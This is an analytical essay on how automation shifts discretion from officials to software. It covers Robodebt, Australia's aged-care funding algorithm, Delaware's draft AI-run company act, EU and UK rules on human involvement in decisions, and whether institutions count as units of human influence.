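Public agencies find it harder than private lenders to hide what they have delegated to software, because auditors, courts and parliamentary committees can demand agency documents. Those documents go back decades, so they also cover automation much older than modern AI.

*Discretion* is the freedom that rules leave an official to choose how to treat a particular case. A rule that needy students may receive a grant leaves the official to decide who is needy, while a rule with a fixed income limit leaves much less to decide. *Dimensions of Discretion* (Hupe, 2013) describes the concept as many-faceted. An official can also have discretion on paper but lack it in practice, which is the same gap as between formal and real authority.

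### From the counter to the code

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how discretion changed in two Dutch agencies as they automated. The officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. The officials could also be arbitrary. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education, and a girl could get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

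The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Printing standard letters required standard categories of decision, which in turn required standard information, so automating each step forced the agency to formalise the one before. By the early 1980s, officials were still responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law then set out in detail how to assess applications, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. Once students could submit their data electronically, the agency needed few clerks.

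Bovens and Zouridis call the stages of this change street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

| Stage | What staff do with a case | Who holds the discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Meet the applicant and weigh the circumstances | Mostly the official who handles the case |
| Screen-level | Fill in fixed forms and process the computer's result | The official keeps a little, and the people who write the decision rules gain the rest |
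| System-level | Nothing, unless somebody objects | The designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn the law into code |

Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine. The new law no longer allowed prosecutors to reduce the fine if a driver proved that a traffic sign was missing.

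A law never specifies everything a computer program needs, so the program's designers have discretion over how to define vague terms and which other agencies' records to use. The designers of the student grant system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which the administrative court rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the error applies to every applicant rather than only to those one official handles.

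### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, demanded money from people who had received welfare benefits. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reconstructed how the scheme worked. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview.

Australian law based each benefit payment on what the person earned in that fortnight, but employers reported earnings to the tax office for a whole year or part of one. The scheme divided the reported total evenly among the fortnights it covered and compared this average with what the person had declared. If the average was higher and the person could not explain why, the scheme treated them as having hidden income and owing money.

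A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work, claim a benefit and truthfully declare no income. The year's earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 over 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the false overpayment is A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, and Robodebt's 10% penalty would bring the demand to A$2,860. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

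This is school arithmetic, and a spreadsheet could have done it. Robodebt used nothing like modern AI.

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had matched its records against tax data for years, but only to choose which files to examine. Its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if the discrepancy remained, ask the employer for exact dates and amounts. At that pace, they would have needed about 43 years to review the 866,857 cases that Robodebt was first meant to cover.

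Robodebt removed nearly all of these checks. People had to disprove the figure themselves, online, for periods up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. If a person did not reply, the system averaged the income and raised the debt. The 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed.

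The government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

### Who could have stopped it?

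The compliance officers could no longer stop a bad debt, but many people above them could have stopped the whole scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. Officials told two ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee the following month did not mention averaging and stated no legislation was necessary. The committee had formal authority over the scheme, but approved it without the information most likely to have changed its members' minds.

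*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who raised concerns in 2014 about the lack of testing, and other public servants who felt silenced.

By January 2017, newspapers were widely reporting false debts. The Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers attacked its critics instead. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, accepted the departments' explanations and reported in April that the system's rules reflected the law. Tribunal members kept setting aside individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised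 in draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, after two court challenges and an opinion from its own Solicitor-General.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred, and it did not refer anyone for prosecution.

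Robodebt therefore resembles the version of the automated lender in which the founder still controls the settings. Ministers could end income averaging with an announcement, and eventually they did. Automation had removed the officers who would have caught the false debts one by one, so the public depended on a few senior people who were misinformed, unwilling to act, or dishonest.

### An assessor who cannot change the result

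Australia now uses an algorithm to decide how much home-care funding an older person receives. An assessor visits or phones the person and enters answers about things like mobility and cognition into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which assigns a funding level. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, so it too is simpler than modern AI. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

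The new funding system began the following month. Under early guidance, assessors would have had an override, according to Liao, a writer for an aged-care guide, but the government removed it before the launch. Under the instructions in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), assessors may depart from the tool's result to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, but may not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

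The aged care minister told Parliament that the Integrated Assessment Tool's algorithm "does not replace assessor input" (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Department officials described the assessor's role more exactly at a Senate hearing, which The Medical Republic covered in *What are human assessors good for*. A senator asked what the official who signs the assessment was for if that person could not change the funding level. An assistant secretary replied that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately describe the person being assessed.

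On that account, the assessor does not decide the funding level, even though the process treats the assessor's sign-off as a decision. Assessors still have some discretion in how they answer the questions. Recording a person's balance as poor instead of fair may change the result, and experienced assessors could learn which answers matter. The algorithm does not receive their free-text notes, but the notes help the assessor write a support plan.

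The officials could not tell the senators how often people had challenged results. They did report around 800 requests for internal review since November 2025. Reviewers had finished 181 of these and changed the result in 24, or about 13%. That figure does not measure the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review probably have stronger complaints than those who don't. Some of the 24 results may also have changed because of corrected answers rather than a reviewer's disagreement with the algorithm.

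The department defends the tool by citing the 22,000 trial assessments behind it. But Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed the trial data, took into account that a person might still make the final funding decision. They considered it outside their scope to judge whether the system was good enough to work without that person. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that no studies show how well the tool's assessments predict the services people later need.

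In October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had not followed two recommendations that the Royal Commission made after Robodebt: that algorithms be published with a clear path to review, and that a body audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, so the number of people with the wrong funding remains unknown. The Ombudsman also asked for a law that would let officials replace a clinically inappropriate result. A parliamentary committee made a similar recommendation a month later, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The government plans a narrower review route, for exceptional circumstances, from January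 2027.

Some courts in the United States leave the official more freedom. They use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, to inform sentencing and parole, but a judge still passes the sentence. Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* describes research which found that the program favours jail over bail for people awaiting trial, because it prioritises preventing new offences over avoiding needless detention. The program's designers made that choice about justice. A judge can reject the score but may not know about the choice behind it, because copyright protects the software. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged this opacity but rejected a constitutional challenge to the program.

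### The case for putting rules in code

Discretion can also harm people, as it did the student who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis take seriously the view that a system-level bureaucracy is the high point of lawful government. Elected lawmakers write a rule, and the software applies it to everyone without considering anything outside the rule. On this view, automation returns to Parliament the power that officials at the counter had been taking.

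An official told a Senate hearing that assessors in Australia's old aged-care system approved about 20–25% of home-care packages at the highest level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Applicants may have been frailer in some places than in others, but the gap is wide enough that differences between assessors probably contributed. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research from 2000 in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that the screen-level stage may be the worst of the three. If so, putting a person back in front of the screen may not fix an automated agency.

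Code returns control to law-makers only if it matches the law they passed. Robodebt's code contradicted the law, and tribunal rulings that exposed this changed individual cases but not the code. Law-makers must also understand the choices in the code before they make its results binding. The Australian Parliament did pass the law that bars assessors from changing a funding level, so the tool has more democratic backing than Robodebt had. But the department published information about the algorithm only in October 2026, eleven months after the system began, and the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could reproduce its results. Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliaments review such systems before they start, with expert help, and that citizens be able to read the decision rules online.

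Even when code is accurate and published, cases will arise that its writers did not foresee. Bovens and Zouridis would add hardship clauses, which let a person ask an official to consider unusual circumstances. Exceptions can bring back the unequal treatment that the code removed, and an unrestricted override probably would. An agency could limit this by requiring a written reason for each exception and publishing the totals. If assessors in every region kept raising the funding level for people with dementia, the rule would be at fault, and lawmakers could correct it for everyone. An agency that allows no exceptions has to learn about such faults from complaints, which come mostly from people who are well enough to complain.

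## Does the law require a human to be in charge?

Robodebt broke the law by treating an average as proof of income. It also left officials out of each case, but whether that is illegal is a separate question that depends on which law applies. Company law determines who may run an organisation, while data protection and AI laws determine when a person must take part in a particular decision.

Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. The state's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, which excludes companies and machines. A Delaware corporation therefore could not do what Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund did when it gave an AI, SKAI, a vote on its board.

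The rule limits who can sit on the board but not how much directors can leave to others. They may delegate the running of the business, and they may rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts. In 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting in which they barely examined the price. The next year, Delaware's legislature let corporations exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness.

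Directors must also oversee the company, but this duty is hard to breach. As *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* explains, Delaware courts require a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. In *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) found that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI. A board that ratified an AI's recommendations every month and had a working system for reporting problems would probably meet this duty.

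### A company with nobody in it

A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible than a corporation. It needs no board, and its owners, called members, write an operating agreement that determines how the company makes decisions. In articles published in 2014 and 2015, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing LLC law made it possible to have a company with no human member.

In Bayern's method, a person forms an LLC and becomes its only member. That person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software determines, then transfers money or other property to the company and resigns. The company can still own property and make contracts, and its agreement still binds it to follow the software.

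The software does not need to be a legal person. Contracts already give legal effect to events nobody chooses, such as a share index reaching a certain level, and Bayern argued that an operating agreement could give legal effect to a program's output in the same way.

One objection is that the company would not last, because many American states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern answered that the founder could remove this rule in the operating agreement, because the model statute many states follow does not list it among the provisions an agreement cannot change. Two LLCs could also become members of each other before their founders resigned, so neither would lack a member. Delaware's statute makes the single-LLC version harder, because a company that loses its last member dissolves unless somebody takes over the membership, normally within 90 days.

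The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes and argued that software cannot gain legal personhood this way under LLC law. The law professor Lynn LoPucki thought the method could work and considered it dangerous, partly because criminals would have the most use for a company with no owner to punish. States that compete for company registrations would also have little reason to prevent it. Nobody seems to have tested the method in court.

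Even if Bayern's argument is legally sound, people may still be in control. Someone has to pay for the servers and update the software, and a founder who resigned but kept the passwords would still have real authority. The argument shows at most that there might be no legal consequence if nobody had such authority.

Government officials have taken this possibility seriously. Government Technology reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Her view is compatible with Bayern's argument, in which a person starts the company and then leaves. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2024) considers a more direct route, in which the law grants personhood to a self-aware AI, which then serves as a director or manager itself.

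### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company Act

Delaware is considering a third approach that would let an AI run a company but require somebody to own it. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Its manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". Under section 81-301, the manager runs the business and must document every action it takes in a signed record.

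Each AIC has exactly one member, who supplies the capital and receives the profits. The member can be a person or a Delaware entity, such as a corporation or an LLC. At first, the member would always be an entity, because AICs could operate only within a regulatory sandbox (a trial programme), which individuals could not apply to join.

| What the member might want to do | What the draft allows |
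|---|---|
| Set the terms | Amend the operating agreement and the statement of purpose, and change the agent's abilities and training |
| Inspect | Read any record the company keeps (section 81-705) |
| Go to court | Start a lawsuit in the company's name, which only the member may do |
| Stop | Dissolve the company at any time (section 81-601) |
| Manage | Run the business only while it has no AI manager, and appoint a new one within 30 days |

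The last rule requires an AIC to have an AI agent, which reverses the usual concern about automation. If an AIC goes 30 days without one, a creditor or a state official can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles company disputes, to dissolve it. A member who managed better than the software could not simply keep running the AIC without an AI agent, but could close it and carry on the business through an ordinary LLC.

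A member has less control over a single decision than over policy. Suppose an AIC leases vans to businesses, and its agent refuses a bakery that once paid late. The member may think the refusal is foolish, but membership alone does not authorize it to sign the lease for the company. The member can amend the operating agreement so that one late payment no longer matters, and the agent must then comply, but the bakery still has to wait for the agent to reconsider.

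The member might prefer a rule that sends every refusal to a person, but the draft does not make clear whether it would be allowed. The agent must obey the operating agreement, but the agreement may not alter the section that puts the agent in charge. A spending limit would probably be valid, while a clause requiring human approval for every lease might amount to taking over management from the agent.

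The AIC's member still has far more control than the automated lender's credit committee, which ratifies a supplier's cut-off score. The member could change the rule, retrain the agent or replace it. The power to stop the business also has practical backing, because an applicant must swear before joining the sandbox that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate its agent.

The member inspecting the records could not read them all if the agent took 2,000 actions a day. At a minute per action, each day's records would take more than 33 hours to read, so the member would need to sample them or search them with software. The draft requires a record of each action but not of the reasons for it, so the record might show that the agent turned the bakery away but not mention the late payment.

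An AIC's member can be a company, so tracing the AIC to a person may take several steps. The draft blocks the simplest versions of Bayern's method by dissolving an AIC that has no member and by forbidding one AIC to be the member of another. It does not expressly rule out a circle through ordinary companies. One AIC could own an LLC that is the member of a second AIC, and the second could own the LLC that is the member of the first. Each would have to name a human representative, but a representative acts on behalf of the member and need not have any power over it. The committee that admits companies to the sandbox could refuse such an arrangement.

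Officials outside the company would keep considerable power over it. An administrator could suspend a test and order the company dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe it was harming the state's residents. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox would end after 30. Only entities could be customers in a test, so an AIC could lease a van to the bakery company but not to the baker personally. People could still be harmed, for example if one of the vans was unsafe.

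### Who would pay for the agent's mistakes?

The member's reasons to use its powers depend on what it stands to lose. If the company was adequately capitalised when the harm occurred, the draft generally shields the member from liability. The exceptions are fraud, wilful violations of the law, and business outside the company's stated purpose that the member knew or should have known about. The last exception gives the member a reason to watch which business the agent enters, but less reason to watch how the agent treats people within that business.

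Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the shield is too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In *Alternative Entities*, Jenkins (2026) objects to protecting the owners of such a company at all, and mentions that another commentator, Ann Lipton, doubts the protection would work.

Both criticisms have some support in the draft's text. Suppose an AIC with $1 million in assets loses a lawsuit for $10 million. The draft requires the member to add whatever capital is needed to keep the company adequately capitalized, which means, among other things, that its assets exceed its liabilities. Creditors may enforce that obligation, so the member might owe more than $9 million. But another section relieves members of personal liability for the company's debts, including "by way of contribution". Until a court reconciled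 the two provisions, members would not know how much they could owe for an unsupervised agent's actions.

Supporters argue that the company form would make AI agents easier to hold responsible. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) contend in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that agents will do business whether or not they have legal status, and that without it they will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. An AIC would have a name, some capital and a log of its actions. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the plan, says agents are already making transactions for which no one is clearly accountable when something goes wrong, according to Spotlight Delaware.

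Callahan's argument is weaker when an identifiable business uses the agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer, without needing a special company for the chatbot. An AIC could leave such a customer worse off, because they would have to claim against a separate company with limited assets. The supporters' case is stronger for agents that nobody admits to owning, but the people who run those agents have little reason to volunteer for a supervised trial.

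The state also has money at stake. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's income. LoPucki feared this kind of competition between states, although the draft is much stricter than competing for registrations would require.

A further objection concerns Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI compliance software and leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the firm helped design the programme, and that its founder and chief executive, John Nay, wrote the public case for it with the official who would run it. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would chair the admitting committee, appoint two of its ten voting members and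 set the minimum capital.

A shared interest doesn't make the rules bad, and legislators can read the draft themselves. The conflict would matter more once the trial began and somebody had to judge whether it had worked. The companies' submissions to the state would be exempt from public-records requests, and courts could not review the committee's decisions under the state's usual administrative procedure. The committee would have to publish a final report, but outsiders would have little evidence to check it against.

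On 26 October 2026, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly as of 19 November. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

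### When a decision needs a person

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan can be such a decision. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

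Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an institution needs more than a token human gesture, such as a signature, to escape the rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The lender's committee members have the authority, but they cannot consider an applicant's data in six seconds. Australia's home-care assessors would be a harder case, because they cannot change the funding level but do choose the answers that produce it.

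The EU's Court of Justice considered who makes an automated decision in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

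The judges were concerned about a gap in protection, because a lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would owe no explanation if it had made no decision. Their solution assigns responsibility according to who has real authority over the decision, not who has formal authority. This could make the software supplier responsible in the invented lender's case, since the supplier's score and cut-off settle nearly every application. But the court gave no figure for how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

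The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those used for credit scoring, recruitment and deciding eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

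The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they judge each case. A trained committee that could reverse any output but never did might comply. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

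Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a token gesture by a human is not enough. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things like someone's reliability. The government may make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

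The same Act relaxed the consequences of failing the test. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions entirely to software, provided they inform the people affected and offer them human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British lender could admit that its committee plays no meaningful part and lawfully continue, as long as it had a person review the cases of applicants who asked. That would give applicants some protection, but it would not give the committee back control of the lending rule.

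Judges can examine human involvement closely. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had and nobody had spoken to the drivers.

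Such scrutiny depends on somebody bringing a case. Neither EU law nor the British Act requires an organisation to count how often its reviewers change an output or how long they spend on each one. Under the EU guidance, organisations should record in their data protection assessments how much humans are involved, and the AI Act will require those using high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A lender could describe its weekly meeting in the assessment and store all the logs without calculating that each applicant got six seconds of review.

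## Should an institution count as a unit of human influence?

Even if the automated lender complied with every law on human oversight, it would still be unclear whose influence its loans represent. "Gradual Disempowerment" makes a claim about humanity as a whole, so testing it requires adding up influence. The *unit of analysis* is the kind of thing whose influence a researcher counts, which could be a person, an organisation, a state or humanity. The lender's tenfold growth counts in full if the unit is the organisation, but perhaps not at all if it is the person.

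One answer is to count an institution as a unit of human influence, much like a person. Another is to count only people and divide the institution's actions among them. A compromise is to treat the institution as a channel for human influence, so that its outward power counts as human only to the extent that people inside or outside control it.

### A verdict that no judge agrees with

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right, distinct from the people in them. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act on both.

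List's argument for including organisations starts from how social scientists explain events. Economists predict a firm's prices by assuming that the firm seeks profit. Scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that if nobody can explain a collective's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, just as we believe in gravity because physics requires it. The argument excludes a crowd of pedestrians, because treating the crowd as an agent does not help explain its behaviour. It also excludes workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

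A sceptic can reply that "the firm wants profit" is only shorthand for what its managers want. The standard response uses a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. All three agree that he does only if the contract was valid and his work fell short of its terms.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the work fall short? | Does the builder owe damages? |
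|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Judge Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's positions contradict one another. Most of the judges think the contract was valid, most think the work fell short, and most think the builder owes nothing. The court must issue one coherent judgment, so it cannot follow the majority on every question. If the judges vote on the two conditions and apply the law to the result, the builder must pay, although two of the three think it owes nothing. If they vote only on the damages, the builder pays nothing, but no majority supports any reason for that outcome.

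Suppose there is a third condition, that the customer complained in time, and each judge rejects a different one of the three. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the court orders damages that all three judges consider unjustified. List and Pettit conclude that a group's view on an issue cannot, in general, be a simple function of its members' views on that same issue. The group's views still depend on its members' views, but on their views across all the issues.

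There are also practical reasons for counting organisations. People can achieve much of what they do only through them. A judge needs a court to order someone to pay damages, and nobody runs a railway alone. Most of the data are also about organisations. Companies file accounts, agencies publish budgets, and surveys of AI adoption usually count firms, so a researcher who refused to use organisational data would have little to work with.

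The judges in the table have plenty of control over the verdict, however, so the discursive dilemma doesn't show that members lack control over what their group decides. If the court votes on the conditions and Judge Baker changes her mind about the contract, that condition fails by two votes to one and the builder keeps the money. A result can depend on every member's opinion even when it differs from all of them. At the automated lender, by contrast, the credit committee might agree with most of the refusals but be unable to change any of them. Showing that an organisation is an agent therefore doesn't settle whether its influence is human.

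### Counting the same loan twice

The case for counting only persons begins with the claim that organisations do not matter in themselves. List accepts that they have no experiences of their own, and argues that they should have legal rights only where those rights serve people or other beings that do matter in themselves. If we care about human influence because we care about humans, it seems natural to credit it to individual people.

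Many social theorists also build their explanations from individuals. Coleman (1981), in *Authority*, starts with purposeful persons who control certain resources and treats organisations as something for the theory to explain. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's account with research on how individuals come to share intentions. If that research can explain what firms and courts do, List's argument from explanation is much weaker.

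The strongest reason not to count an institution in addition to its members is that this counts the same influence twice. Suppose 500 households own a lending cooperative that makes 20,000 loans a year. If a tally credits the households with 20,000 loans and the cooperative with another 20,000, it comes to 40,000, although only 20,000 loans were made. If the cooperative belongs to a national federation and the tally includes that too, the total reaches 60,000. Economists avoid the same mistake when they measure national income. If a farmer sells wheat for $1, a miller turns it into $2 of flour and a baker turns the flour into $3 of bread, the economy has produced $3 of output, not $6.

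Double counting also distorts comparisons. A country whose citizens act through unions, parties and federations would appear to have more human influence than one whose citizens achieve the same things directly, just because the first country has more layers of organization.

Avoiding double counting means dividing each institution's influence among its people, which is difficult. Giving full credit to each person who could have changed the outcome alone can produce the wrong total. If three judges unanimously order damages, none of them could have changed the result alone, so none gets credit and the court's influence is counted as zero. If they split two to one, either judge in the majority could have changed the result, so both get full credit and the court's influence is counted twice. Equal shares would fix the total but would credit the dissenting judge with a third of an order she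 opposed. Voting theorists have better methods, but these also need information about how the institution decides.

### What people give up when they pool their resources

Both ways of counting can hide a loss of power that sociologists noticed long before AI. In *Loss of Power* (1973), James Coleman built on Berle and Means's finding that modern companies separate ownership from control. Owners normally have both the right to benefit from what they own and the right to decide how to use it. People who invest in a corporate body, or join one, hand over the right to decide in the hope of larger benefits. Coleman argued that they often get those benefits but lose power. The paper offers ways to calculate that loss across a society and discusses how people try to regain control.

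Suppose each of the 500 households used to have $20,000 of savings, which it could lend to a neighbour on whatever terms it liked. Together they have $10 million, so they can spread their risks and reach far more borrowers. But a household that wants to help its neighbour must now persuade the cooperative's manager or a majority of the other members. The cooperative has more outward power than the households had separately, but each household has less say over its own money. The automated lender involves the same trade, though here it requires no technology more advanced than a ledger.

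Coleman extended the argument in the lectures published as *Power and the Structure of Society*. According to a hostile review in Kirkus Reviews (1973), the book argues that society is divided into individual people and "corporate actors", and that the corporate actors seem to have more power. Coleman's remedies, according to the review, included creating countervailing power inside each corporate body and returning power to individuals such as owners and parents. The most concrete proposal was school vouchers. A voucher lets parents take their money to another school, which is a form of control from outside, but gives them no vote on how a school teaches.

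In *Authority*, Coleman gives a reason why people may not try to regain control. Someone who joins a union expects to benefit from what the union does with its authority. An employee gets a wage instead, whatever the employer's goals are, and so has less reason to care about democratic control. A saver who wants only a steady return from a cooperative is in much the same position, and has little reason to attend its annual meeting as long as the returns continue.

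But Coleman also assumed that a corporate body must act through natural persons, since it is intangible. That was a safe assumption in 1981, when a cooperative needed a manager and clerks, so at least some of the power its members lost passed to other people. AI agents remove this guarantee, because if software lends the cooperative's money, the power the households gave up may not pass to anyone.

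This possibility is the best reason to treat an institution as a channel. American law already contains a version of the idea. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate spending in elections. *Fallacies of Corporate Analysis* (2020) points out that the decision depended on the view that a corporation is an association through which its members exercise their own right to free speech, not on corporations being persons. Justice Stevens, dissenting, asked who is really speaking when a business corporation buys a political advertisement. He thought it was presumably not the customers or employees, who usually have no say.

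Someone who thinks of institutions as channels for human influence would ask Stevens's question about everything an institution does: whose judgement could have changed it? If the shareholders, the manager or a regulator could have changed an action, it counts as their influence. If nobody's judgement could have changed it, the institution has still affected people, but no human has exercised influence through it.

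Ownership alone does not settle whether an institution should count as a unit of human influence. Geser (2002) argues in *Organizations as Social Actors* that owners' demands, such as a return on investment, are too general to determine managers' specific decisions. Attributing the automated lender's refusals in the coastal town to its investors would therefore overstate their influence.

The drawback is that the data are harder to get than a count of organisations. Lenders publish how many loans they make but rarely how often a director changed a decision, and nobody can look up what would have happened if the directors had judged differently.

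### Agents that are not human

List goes further than most philosophers in comparing organisations with machines, describing a group agent as a kind of AI that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. But one difference matters a great deal for counting. People constitute a group agent, in that its judgements depend on theirs, as a court's verdict depends on its judges, whereas they only cause an AI system. They design it and switch it on, but its later judgements need not change when theirs do. List compares an AI system's designers to the parents of an adult, who shaped their child but are not normally responsible for what the child does.

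A lender could stop depending on people's judgements without changing its name. Its committee's judgements made up its lending policy before the automation, but afterwards they are only part of the policy's history. The lender may be an agent both before and after the change, and its behaviour may even fit an economist's model better afterwards. However, List and Pettit's argument supports calling its influence human only while its judgements still depend on people.

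List is mainly concerned with responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that holding organisations themselves responsible can close gaps like this. List's later paper extends the idea to AI, proposing that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can respond to moral reasons or somebody has taken on liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring a moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

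Responsibility is different from influence. A court could fine a company with no people in it, but the fine would not mean that humans made the company's decisions.

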